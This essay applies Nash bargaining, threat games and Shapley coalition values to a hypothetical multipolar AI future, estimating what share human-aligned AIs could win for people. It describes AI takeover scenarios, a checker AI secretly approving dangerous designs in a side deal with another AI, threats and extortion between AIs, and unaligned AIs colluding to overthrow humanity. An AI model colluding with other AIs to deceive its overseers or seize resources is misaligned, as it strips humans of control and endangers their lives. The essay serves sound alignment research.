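# How much weight humanity would have if only human-aligned AIs bargained for it

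## The question: human interests represented only by human-aligned AIs

In the literature on advanced AI, a multipolar scenario is a future in which several AI systems, each far more capable than any person, hold most of the world's power and pursue different goals. These AIs could fight over chips, power stations, factories, land, and eventually whatever energy and matter spacecraft can reach. But fighting would destroy things they could all use, so they would have a reason to bargain instead. If people took no part in the bargaining, what they got would depend on whether any of the AIs wanted what people want, and on how much those AIs could win.

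The idea dates back to at least 2014, when *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggested that AIs serving different owners may conclude that they need to cooperate to protect the humans they serve, and may then negotiate a shared utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by desirability).

All of this assumes that several AIs survive long enough to negotiate. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine that assumption in a draft paper, using a simple timing model. The first powerful AI has a motive to disable its rivals before they can resist. It succeeds if it can prepare an attack before the second AI, which starts later, can prepare a defence. If the second AI starts an average of 60 time units later, and attack and defence take 6 and 3 units to prepare, a single AI almost certainly ends up with everything. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence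 time, the chance of that falls to about 0.3%. These numbers only illustrate the model, but the philosophers lean, provisionally, towards parameter values that favour a single winner. So a negotiation among several AIs is possible, but it may not be the most likely outcome.

### Why people might have no seat

The best-known argument that humans would be absent from the bargaining is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks the natural outcome is that the 20 "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". A promise is useful only if the other side can tell whether the promiser will keep it. An AI is a program, and another AI of similar ability might inspect its code and work out how it will behave. People can't reason reliably about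 a superintelligence's code, so they can't check its promises or join a scheme that depends on checking them.

He gives an example in which one AI designs microscopic machines and its human owners have a second AI check the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, the checker with paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that people would have wanted it to stop, and the owners may never learn of the deal.

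Yudkowsky gives point 34 one sentence and calls the outcome obvious, which seems too strong. The argument depends on AIs understanding one another's workings, yet he stresses in the same list how opaque neural networks are to the people who build them. Superintelligences might find each other opaque too. AIs that develop slowly, inside a working legal system, might also keep dealing with people under its rules.

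People could still lose their place in the bargain even if no AI could read another's code. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humanity and a population of AIs. People's leverage in the model comes from what the AIs would lose without human labour and infrastructure, and from the damage people could do if talks failed. With both expressed as fractions of what the AIs could produce, AIs with no concern for humans leave humans better off than before AI only if the two fractions add up to more than the share of resources humans need for that. If the AIs would lose 5% of their output without human help and 3% in a conflict, the total of 8% is too little when humans need 10% of the resources.

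The same calculation applies to legal protections for people. Laws help as long as the AIs would lose a lot by breaking them, relative to what they can produce. Mohseni assumes in his model, rather than derives from it, that human leverage shrinks as AI improves. The assumption is plausible if AIs and robots come to do all the work that people do now.

### The gap in the argument

Suppose Yudkowsky is right about all 20 superintelligences. They have different goals, and point 34 doesn't rule out that one of those goals is the welfare of some humans. That AI could inspect the others, let them inspect it, and join any agreement they make. People would still be absent from the bargaining, but one of the AIs taking part would want what they want. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such an AI, because he argues elsewhere on the list that giving an AI the right values can't be done on the first try.

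Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, and one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner shares those values. If many AIs survive instead, about a tenth of them will be what the two philosophers call "our aligned advocates". They judge having many survivors to be safer, unless the AIs fight long wars that kill people as bystanders.

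The draft has no estimate of how much a tenth of the AIs could obtain. That tenth could own half of the world's chips or hardly any, and the other nine tenths might be able to reach an agreement without it.

### Terms

A *human-aligned AI* is an AI that tries to get what some humans want, so it represents their interests in a negotiation. An *unaligned AI* has goals that give no weight, or almost none, to what humans want.

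Each party has a *resource share*, the fraction of compute, energy, industry and other useful assets it controls before any deal, and a *disagreement point*, what it expects to get if the parties don't reach an agreement. The disagreement point can be worse than what the party had before it met the others because, as Mohseni stresses, a stronger party may take a weaker one's land, energy or materials when talks fail. A peaceful deal that beats the weaker party's disagreement point can therefore still leave it poorer than if the two had never met.

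The *surplus* is the total that all parties gain from an agreement, compared with their disagreement points. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a simple example in which one side wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals and the other wants to leave nature alone. If they fight for full control, each can expect 50 points' worth of what it values. If they agree to help animals using the methods that disturb nature least, each gets 60 for certain. The disagreement point is 50 for each side, and the surplus is 20.

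The agreement gives each party a *settlement share*, the fraction of all resources that it can direct. The AIs might specify who owns what, or they might build a joint successor with a *merged objective*, a single goal that combines the goals of several AIs. A party's *bargaining weight* is the number that multiplies its own goal in the merged objective.

Resource shares can also change before anyone signs an agreement. *Flexible influence* means resources and power, such as money and chips, that their holder can later use for almost any goal. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, humans with equal resources have an equally effective one. The *alignment cost* counts against this assumption. It is the fraction of growth that an AI gives up because it must keep humans safe, informed or in charge. For example, an AI gives up growth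 if it waits for human approval before building each new factory while its rivals build without waiting.

### Three shares that are easy to confuse

Suppose human-aligned AIs control 20% of the world's useful assets before the deal (their resource share), and the deal lets them direct 30% of all resources (their settlement share). What humans get can differ from both shares, because an AI can be on the side of humans and still misjudge what they want or keep some goals of its own. If the AIs spend 80% of their settlement share as humans would wish, then 24% of all resources (0.30 × 0.80) go to what humans want.

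That multiplication may badly understate the loss from a small error in values. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *No Easy Eutopia* that the value of a future is better understood as a product of many factors. If there are five, including who exists, how free they are and what their lives feel like, and the AI gets each four fifths right, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A settlement share of 30% is then worth about 10% instead of 24%. If any factor is close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the AI gets the others right.

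Slight differences in values also matter more as people gain the power to act on them. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to two people who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction has put them far apart. Today, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure can agree on curing diseases with someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want. They would agree on much less if each could redesign minds to fit their theory.

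The error can also weaken the bargaining itself. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, rather than the welfare itself, is less aligned for the purposes of the bargain than it appears to be. But 24% could also be too low, because some resources can serve two parties at once. In Forethought's example, a group that cares about bliss and a group that cares about wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of both. If human-aligned AIs find uses like that, humans gain from resources outside their advocates' share of the settlement. The 24% is a first approximation, and it's hard to say whether it is too high or too low, though the losses from wrong values look potentially much larger than the gains from shared resources.

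An AI counts as human-aligned if it serves some humans, who may be only the owners of one company or the government of one country. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that because a fully aligned system by definition pursues human goals, people with a near-monopoly on such systems would have far more power than any technology gives anyone today. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion by analysing bargaining. If an AI depends on something that one small group controls, that group can stay better off than before AI while everyone else falls behind, unless the AI or the group happens to care about them. So the 24% for "humans" might be shared among eight billion people, or it might go to a few thousand who decide how much to pass on to everyone else.

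### What a small share could buy

Keeping Earth habitable would take a tiny share of the resources available to AIs that can spread through space. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). AIs that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that much energy by leaving a gap for us. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, keeping people alive would mainly delay the AIs' industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Even preserving the whole Earth, not only its people, would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. A settlement share of 0.01% is 100,000 times a billionth.

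An AI might not leave humans their sunlight even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. MIRI compares this to Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion but would not give a stranger $77 merely because it was a tiny part of his wealth; he would have to want to. Humans might not be able to trade for the sunlight either, since an AI may be able to get more from it than they could ever offer.

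Redwood Research agrees that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, but thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they would have a small reason. It could come from training, or from other beings who care about humans and have something to trade. Redwood's notes still put the expected deaths from a takeover by misaligned AIs at about half of the people then living, partly because the takeover itself may kill many. A human-aligned AI with its own share of the settlement seems much more likely to protect people, since it wants them to live and has something to offer in exchange.

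In some cases, an AI's weak preference for human survival would fail to protect people even though sparing them would require little sacrifice. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Or several AIs might be in an industrial race, where any one that slowed down to spare people would lose a substantial part of its resources to the others. A negotiated settlement could help in such a race, because no AI would fall behind if all of them accepted the same delay.

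People may want more than survival, and Mohseni's model gives the share of resources they would need to be as well off as before AI. If AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, the model's working formula puts that share at 1/*s*, so a hundredfold gain in productivity means that 1% is enough. The required share can't keep shrinking forever, since people need some land, food and energy however good the technology is. The formula also measures only material welfare, and people who live comfortably on 1% of resources may still have little say over how the rest are used.

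Forethought distinguishes moral views that a small fraction of resources can nearly satisfy from views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources, such as the view that the best future has as many happy lives as possible. Groups with these two kinds of view can sometimes both get nearly the best future they could imagine. For example, the first group could take the Milky Way and make it pleasant by ordinary standards, while the second takes every other galaxy within reach. If human-aligned AIs represent people with the first kind of view, a 1% share of the settlement may serve them almost as well as 50%, but for people with the second kind, 1% would achieve only about a fiftieth of what 50% would.

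## Bargaining theory: how resources turn into a share of the settlement

Take the smallest case, in which one human-aligned AI and one unaligned AI have to divide everything between them. Both would prefer a deal to a fight, but many different deals beat a fight for both, and each AI wants the one that gives it the most. The best-known way to pick one is a rule that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived from four conditions on a reasonable agreement:

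- No other available agreement would make both sides better off.
- If the two sides are in mirror-image positions, they gain equally.
- Removing options that the two sides wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.
- It makes no difference what units we use to measure each side's satisfaction.

The only agreement that meets all four conditions is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the result stays the same if the first condition is replaced with the requirement that each side ends up strictly better off than at its disagreement point.

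### Dividing one unit of resources

Total resources equal 1. If the AIs fight, the human-aligned AI wins with probability *p*, the fight destroys a fraction *c* of the resources, and the winner takes what is left. The human-aligned AI then expects *p*(1 − *c*) from a fight, and the unaligned AI expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). These are their disagreement points, and they add up to 1 − *c*, so the surplus from a deal is *c*, the amount the fight would have destroyed.

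Suppose that both AIs value resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. Whatever part of the surplus goes to one AI is then lost to the other. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each AI gets half the surplus, and the human-aligned AI's settlement share is

*p*(1 − *c*) + *c*/2

If a side would win 60% of fights and a fight destroys 20% of everything, its share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.58. If it would win only 10% of fights, its share is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.18.

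The formula is a weighted average of *p* and one half, with weight *c* on one half. So the more a fight would destroy, the closer the shares are to equal. With a 10% chance of winning, the human-aligned AI gets 12% of the resources if a fight would destroy a twentieth of them, and 30% if a fight would destroy half.

That result helps a weak advocate, but it depends heavily on the condition about mirror-image positions, which Nash interprets as equal bargaining skill. Without that condition, we know only that neither AI will accept less than it expects from a fight. With *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, the human-aligned AI could get any share from 0.08 to 0.28, and an unaligned AI that negotiates better could hold it close to 0.08.

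The bonus also shrinks as the number of parties grows. If ten equally strong AIs bargain separately and a fight among them would destroy 20%, each expects 0.08 from the fight and gets a tenth of the surplus, for a total of 0.10. Oddly, if the other nine bargained as a single party, a human-aligned AI would get half the surplus, for a total of 0.18. This assumes the nine would need its agreement, which is a question for coalition theory.

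### From resources to a chance of winning

The simplest assumption is that an AI's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the resources. An AI with 20% of the resources would then get 26% of the settlement if a fight would destroy a fifth of everything. It would get 30%, as in the introduction's example, if a fight would destroy a third.

But the larger side in a fight may have a more than proportional advantage, because it can overwhelm the smaller one before taking much damage. Suppose the odds of winning are the square of the ratio of resources. An AI with 20% against 80% then has odds of 1 to 16, or about a 6% chance of winning, and gets about 15% in a settlement. Capability matters too, since a poorer AI with better weapons or hiding places might have much better odds than its resources alone would give it. Nobody knows how resources would affect the odds between superintelligences,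 and the difference between 26% and 15% is large.

The two AIs may also disagree about who would win. Suppose the human-aligned AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the unaligned AI thinks it has a 60% chance. If fighting destroys a fifth of the resources (*c* = 0.2), they expect to get 0.56 and 0.48 of the original total by fighting. Those shares add up to 1.04, so no division of the resources gives both as much as they expect from fighting, and they may fight despite the loss.

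Even if both sides know the true odds, they have a reason to misstate them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the unsolved problems of shared AI. A party that exaggerates what it would get without a deal may persuade the other to offer better terms. In the example, each percentage point that the human-aligned AI can add to its rival's estimate of *p* raises its own share by 0.8 of a percentage point.

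AIs that could inspect each other might avoid both problems. An AI with a secret weapon might worry that proving the weapon exists would make it useless. Its rival could commit in advance to giving it a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the weapon, so the AI would still benefit from the weapon after revealing it. This requires the rival's commitment to be visible and binding, which is difficult to arrange between two parties who don't yet have a deal.

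### When a fight is worse for people

A war between AIs could kill people by wrecking farms, power grids or the atmosphere, and an unaligned AI wouldn't count those deaths as a loss. Suppose that, whoever wins, a fight causes the human-aligned side an extra loss of *k*, in the same units as resources. Its disagreement point then falls by *k*, and its share of the settlement falls by *k*/2.

With *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.3, the human-aligned AI's disagreement point is 0.48 − 0.3 = 0.18, and its rival's is still 0.32. The surplus is now 0.5, so each gains 0.25, and the human-aligned AI's share drops from 0.58 to 0.43. Peace is worth 0.3 more than before to the human-aligned AI, but no more to its rival. Nash's rule splits that extra value equally, and the human-aligned AI can only transfer its rival's half, 0.15, as resources.

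A weak advocate could lose almost everything this way. With *p* = 0.1, its share falls from 0.18 to 0.03. If *k* were 0.36, its share under the formula would be zero, even though people need some resources to stay alive.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. Many people would care much more about the first 1% of the universe than about the last 1%, so an AI that represents them faithfully would be reluctant to gamble with their share. Suppose the value it puts on a share is the square root of that share, which means that four times the resources are only twice as good. A 60% chance of 0.8 is then worth 0.6 × √0.8, or about 0.537, the same as 0.29 for certain. The unaligned AI still values resources linearly and expects 0.32 from a fight. Nash's rule maximises

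(√*x* − 0.537)(0.68 − *x*)

where *x* is the human-aligned AI's share, and the maximum is at about 0.47. The human-aligned AI is as likely to win a fight as before, but it loses 11 percentage points because it dislikes the gamble.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be risk-averse. An AI whose utility is the square root of its money, for example, would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. An AI with preferences like these might also prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. In the bargaining model, the training helps people a lot if it makes the unaligned AI risk-averse, but hurts them if a careful developer trains only its own well-behaved AI this way.

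| Settlement share of the human-aligned AI (*c* = 0.2) | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both AIs value resources linearly | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| A fight also harms people (*k* = 0.3) | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Only the human-aligned AI is risk-averse | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Only the unaligned AI is risk-averse | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Both AIs are risk-averse | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Uncertainty about what the other bargainer will do, called strategic risk, matters as well as uncertainty about the fight. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, showed that how much someone values a bargaining opportunity depends on their attitude to strategic risk. An AI that is happy to bet at known odds might still give in early because it can't predict how its opponent will respond to a tough demand.

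A human-aligned AI can't simply train away these weaknesses. It tries to avoid a fight because it cares whether people die, and it avoids gambles because the people it serves would avoid them. It could pretend to be tougher, but that would fail against a rival that can read its code.

### Threats

Nash originally considered only cases where neither side can affect the other without its consent, which leaves out wars. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to two-person games in general, including games where the players can hurt each other. Write *d*ₕ and *d*ᵤ for the disagreement points of the human-aligned and unaligned AIs. With linear values, the human-aligned AI's share is

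½ + (*d*ₕ − *d*ᵤ)/2

Only the difference between the two disagreement points matters, so an AI gains as much by lowering its rival's as by raising its own by the same amount. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the same feature in a family of solutions that includes Nash's. In the games that determine the payoffs, each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other side's.

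In forum discussions of how AIs might merge, people have imagined a paperclip-maximising AI with a button that destroys half of what the human side values. They argue that it wouldn't have to press the button. Both AIs would know what would happen if they failed to agree, so the merged AI would make more paperclips from the start. In the first example, the threat cuts the human-aligned AI's disagreement point from 0.48 to 0.24 and its share from 0.58 to 0.46. The threat increases the paperclip AI's share as long as pressing the button would lower its own disagreement point by less than 0.24.

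The usual reply is that an AI can refuse to reward threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an agent benefits from being able to respond to mutually beneficial trade offers, but not from being able to respond to threats. If the paperclip AI can predict that the human-aligned AI will never give in, it has no reason to build the button.

If you never give in to threats, you can lose a lot when someone threatens you anyway, so *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends giving in some of the time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6. Under this policy, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done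 better by offering an even split, but you still get $4 most of the time.

In the button case, the paperclip AI's fair share is 0.42, but it demands 0.54 and expects 0.32 if the human-aligned AI refuses. Under this policy, the human-aligned AI has to accept the demand less than about 45% of the time to make it unprofitable. If the paperclip AI makes the demand anyway, they fight more than half the time, and the human-aligned AI expects about 0.34, compared with 0.46 if it had given in. If the policy deters the demand, the human-aligned AI gets 0.58. So the policy beats giving in only if it deters the paperclip AI at least half the time, and that is before counting any people who die in the fights.

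Committing to refuse threats may not deter them often. A comment on the post points out that while the target wants to commit to refusing whatever the threatener does, the threatener likewise wants to commit to threatening whatever the target does. Each hopes to make the other's strategy pointless. Game theory alone doesn't settle which of them backs down, though targets might get an edge by cooperating with each other.

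Reputation is a better reason for optimism. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion has basically the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining, but giving in to it encourages others to extort you, whereas a successful bargain encourages others to trade with you. An AI that expects many future dealings has a strong reason not to give in to extortion. That reason is much weaker in a settlement that divides everything permanently, because there would be no later threats to deter.

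Refusing threats also gives no protection against harm that the other side would do anyway. If you ignore a bank's warning that it will take your house unless you pay the mortgage, you lose the house, because the bank gains from taking it even if the warning fails to make you pay. Similarly, an AI that would fight for resources and kill people as a side effect isn't making a threat in this sense. By refusing threats, the human-aligned AI might get back the 0.12 it lost to the button, but not the 0.15 it lost because wars kill people.

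### Merged objectives

Instead of dividing the resources, the two AIs could build a successor that serves them both. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, begin with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about such joint agents. Suppose the parties have the same beliefs, and the successor never passes up a change that would help one party without hurting another. Then it must act as if it maximises a weighted sum of their goals:

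*w* × (human-aligned AI's goal) + (1 − *w*) × (unaligned AI's goal)

The number *w* is the human-aligned AI's bargaining weight. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify *w*. As Critch notes, even a machine that serves one player and ignores the other satisfies the theorem's condition. The parties therefore still have to bargain, but they could bargain over the outcome and work out the weights afterwards. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* explains how to start from any outcome that can't be improved for all parties at once and calculate the weights that would make a weighted sum of their utilities select it.

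This fails when both goals are linear in the same resources, because no weight makes the successor aim for the 0.58 that the two AIs agreed on. If *w* is 0.51, every unit of matter adds more to the weighted sum when the successor uses it for the human-aligned AI's goal, so that goal gets everything. If *w* is 0.49, that goal gets nothing. If *w* is exactly 0.5, the successor is indifferent between all divisions.

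One proposed fix is to set the weights by lottery, so that the successor the AIs build serves only the human-aligned AI with probability 0.58 and only its rival with probability 0.42. Nash had already allowed for bargains that use chance to decide who gains. The lottery is as good for both AIs as dividing the resources if they value resources linearly, and it can be better if they don't. Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of the universe to be paperclips, the other wants at least 60% to be staples, and neither cares about anything else. An even division is worthless to both, but a coin flip gives each a 50% chance of getting what it wants.

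For people, though, the lottery means a 42% chance of getting nothing. With square-root values, a certain share of 0.58 is worth 0.76, while a 58% chance of everything is worth only 0.58. A human-aligned AI should therefore push hard to divide the resources instead of holding a lottery. It could also try Critch's suggestion of adjusting the goals very slightly, so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. The weighted sum is then highest somewhere between all and nothing.

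When goals curve like this, fixed weights can produce a real division, but the weights needn't match the shares. If both AIs have square-root values, the ratio of their shares is the square of the ratio of their weights. A weight of 0.54 gives the human-aligned AI its 0.58 share, while a weight of 0.10 gives it only about 1.2% of the resources. If their values are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, a weight of 0.10 gives it exactly 10%. Numbers such as the 50/25/25 division in one of the written scenarios are therefore hard to interpret until we know whether they are weights or shares, and how the AIs value resources.

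### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about the facts. Critch and Russell show that parties who disagree can both prefer a plan that favors whoever turns out to be right. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

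A robot with fixed weights can't carry out that plan. It halves the cake whenever Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it favours the same person whatever the colour. To get 27 each, Alice and Bob need weights that change with what the robot sees. The robot multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has observed since, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The party that gave the observations a higher probability therefore gains influence over what the robot does next.

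Suppose the human-aligned AI starts with a weight of 0.2. Something then happens that it thought 90% likely and its rival thought 30% likely. The new weights are in the ratio 0.2 × 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.18 to 0.24, so the human-aligned AI's weight rises to 0.43. After a second such event, it rises to 0.69. If the two AIs' forecasts had been swapped both times, the human-aligned AI's weight would have fallen to 0.08 and then to 0.03.

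In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule in a small grid world with one goal for each party. The first party believed that the software agent's moves always worked, and the second believed that the ground was slippery and a fifth of the moves would fail. In a world without slipping, the agent set off for the second party's goal but turned towards the first party's after eight successful moves. Each success had multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, which made it about six times larger after eight moves. In a slippery world, the first slip reduced the first party's weight to zero, because that party had considered slips impossible. A human-aligned AI with a merged successor should therefore never treat any outcome as impossible.

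Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing party would expect to get as the first run went on. Its expectations held up until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. A party that has just lost most of its influence may want to pull out, so a merger like this needs enforcement that still works after the first big surprise.

When parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, the merged objective gradually gives more weight to the party that predicts better. A more capable unaligned AI could gain weight this way if a human-aligned AI were overconfident in its own forecasts. A human-aligned AI that recognises its rival as the better forecaster should adopt the rival's forecasts, and the weights then stay where they are. Knowing less might still reduce its weight, since Critch suggests that a party with worse information could give up some of its weight in return for what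 the other knows.

### Goals that barely compete

So far, the two AIs have mostly wanted the same resources. Nash gives an example where tastes differ. Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them, such as a book, a ball and a pen, and they have no money. Bill's belongings are worth 12 to him, and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack four objects in exchange for three, which raises the value of Bill's belongings to 24 and Jack's to 11. Both gain, even though there are no new objects, because the trade moves objects to the person who likes them more.

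AIs might have much more to gain from this kind of trade. Suppose the human-aligned AI represents people who want Earth left intact and care about nothing else, while its rival wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't mind where they are. Give the human goal a value of 1 if Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't, and let the value of the paperclip goal be the fraction of all reachable resources that becomes paperclips. As the introduction noted, sparing Earth probably takes less than a billionth of those resources. A merged successor therefore spares it as long as

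*w* > (1 − *w*) × 0.000000001

A weight of about a billionth is enough. With a weight of 1%, the human-aligned AI has ten million times what it needs.

If the people the aligned AI represents want as many happy lives as possible, their goal competes with the unaligned AI's for every galaxy, and a fixed weight of 1% gets them nothing. If they care about both Earth and the number of happy lives, they may save Earth and lose everything else. The calculation also assumes that the unaligned AI is patient. An impatient one might lose much more by sparing Earth.

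### How much depends on the rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different but also respectable set of conditions and arrived at a different rule as the unique solution. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point.

When both AIs have linear values, each could gain at most *c*, so each gets half of *c* and the human-aligned AI's share is still 0.58. When the human-aligned AI has square-root values, the two rules also give it the same share, 0.47, to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

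The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give different shares when people need a substantial but limited amount of resources. Suppose 10% of all resources would satisfy people completely, and any smaller share would satisfy them proportionally less. Suppose also that their AI would have a 10% chance of winning a fight, and any fight would destroy 20% of all resources. Nash's rule gives people the full 10%, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them 7.75%, more than a fifth less than they need. If people want only Earth, both rules give them practically all of it.

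A cruder rule would divide resources in proportion to each AI's chance of winning a fight. A human-aligned AI with a 60% chance would get 0.60 of the resources instead of 0.58. One with a 10% chance would get 0.10 instead of 0.18, so the choice of rule matters much more for a weak advocate.

The AIs might not agree on a rule either. If the weak human-aligned AI insists on its 0.18 and its rival insists on a proportional 0.90, the demands add up to 1.08 and the AIs fight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early advanced AIs could fail in this way, because an AI can be intelligent in other respects and still bargain badly.

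The human-aligned AI can settle for 0.10, or hold out for 0.18 and risk a fight, which is worth 0.08 to it. It should hold out if its rival would back down at least one time in five. If a fight would also kill people, with *k* = 0.3 as before, the threshold rises to four times in five.

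## Coalition theory: whether the other AIs could shut the human-aligned ones out

When only two AIs bargain, neither can get a deal without the other, so even a weak one has some bargaining power. With three AIs, two of them can make a deal with each other, take what the third has, and give it nothing.

### Power in a three-way majority

Suppose a human-aligned AI has 25% of the world's resources, and two unaligned AIs have 40% and 35%. Any group with more than half the resources can take everything and divide it among its members. No AI can do this alone, but any two can.

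A common measure of power in such games is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the AIs join a group one at a time, each gets credit for what it adds to the group, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, works this out for a three-way majority. The second AI to join gives the group its majority and so gets all the credit, while the first and third add nothing. Each AI comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. By this measure, the human-aligned AI, with 25% of the resources, has as much power as the AI with 40%.

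If the shares are 60, 25 and 15, the largest AI can take everything by itself, so the other two have no power, even if they work together. But an AI with a tiny share can still be powerful if the others are evenly matched. The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives the example of a parliament whose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two can outvote the third, so each party again has a third of the power.

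A member can also have votes but no power. According to *The Shapley-Shubik power index for weighted voting games*, this happened to Luxembourg, which had about 5.9% of the votes in the council of the early European Economic Community. Luxembourg had one vote out of 17, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. All the other countries had even numbers of votes, so they could never total exactly 11 and need Luxembourg's vote to pass a proposal.

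Under Nash's rule for two parties, a slightly stronger AI gets a slightly larger share. With three parties, an AI with 2% of the resources has a third of the power if the others have 49% each, but none if they have 51% and 47%. To estimate what human-aligned AIs could win, we therefore need to know both how much compute they will control and how the rest is divided.

The one-third share is also only an average. In any one negotiation, two AIs might well split everything and leave the other with nothing. If every pair is equally likely to form and splits evenly, the human-aligned AI has a two-thirds chance of getting half. With the square-root values from the last section, it values that gamble only as much as a guaranteed 22%. If the unaligned AIs prefer each other and pair up 80% of the time, its expected share falls to 10%.

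### No division is stable

Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) treats the Shapley value and the core as two of the most central ideas in coalition theory. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving and making its own deal. It is empty in the three-way majority game.

Suppose the two unaligned AIs agree to take half each. The human-aligned AI can offer one of them 60% and keep 40%. The excluded AI can then offer the human-aligned AI 50%, and so on without end. No division is stable, because any two of the AIs could take everything together, and no division can give everything to every pair at once.

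That helps a human-aligned AI that the others have excluded, as long as they can still change their minds. If two AIs can make a binding deal, the bidding stops when the first pair signs. An AI that has to ask people before making an offer could easily be too late.

### How strong a coalition has to be

A bare majority may not be enough to take everything. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe four parties, A, B, C and D, that divide $100 million by vote. Under simple majority rule the core is empty, meaning that for any division, some majority could do better by agreeing on a different one. If an 80% majority is required, no group can win without both A and B, and any division of all the money between those two is stable, even though C and D get nothing.

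For AIs, the majority they need depends on how hard it is to seize resources that someone else is defending. Suppose a group takes everything if its share of the resources reaches some threshold. A group below the threshold keeps what it has, unless the remaining AIs are strong enough to take it. The Shapley values for shares of 40, 35 and 25 are then:

| Share of resources needed to take everything | Unaligned AI with 40% | Unaligned AI with 35% | Human-aligned AI with 25% |
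| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 62% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 48% | 43% | 8% |
| 80% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

At 70%, only the two unaligned AIs can team up to rob the third. The human-aligned AI still has some power because it can pay either of them for protection. It adds its own 25% to a group in the two of six orders where it joins straight after one unaligned AI, and nothing in the other four, so it adds about 8% on average. At 80%, no pair can rob the third AI, so all three keep what they have.

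If defence gets a little easier, the human-aligned AI may be worse off, because it stops being a useful partner in an attack but can still be a victim of one. It is safe only when defence is easy enough to stop an attack by all the others together.

### Why unaligned AIs might prefer each other

The Shapley value treats every order of joining a coalition as equally likely, but some AIs may be much more willing to work together than others. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted a critique by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin of a scenario in which unaligned AIs take over the world. Researchers argued in the comments about whether such AIs would side with each other. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils".

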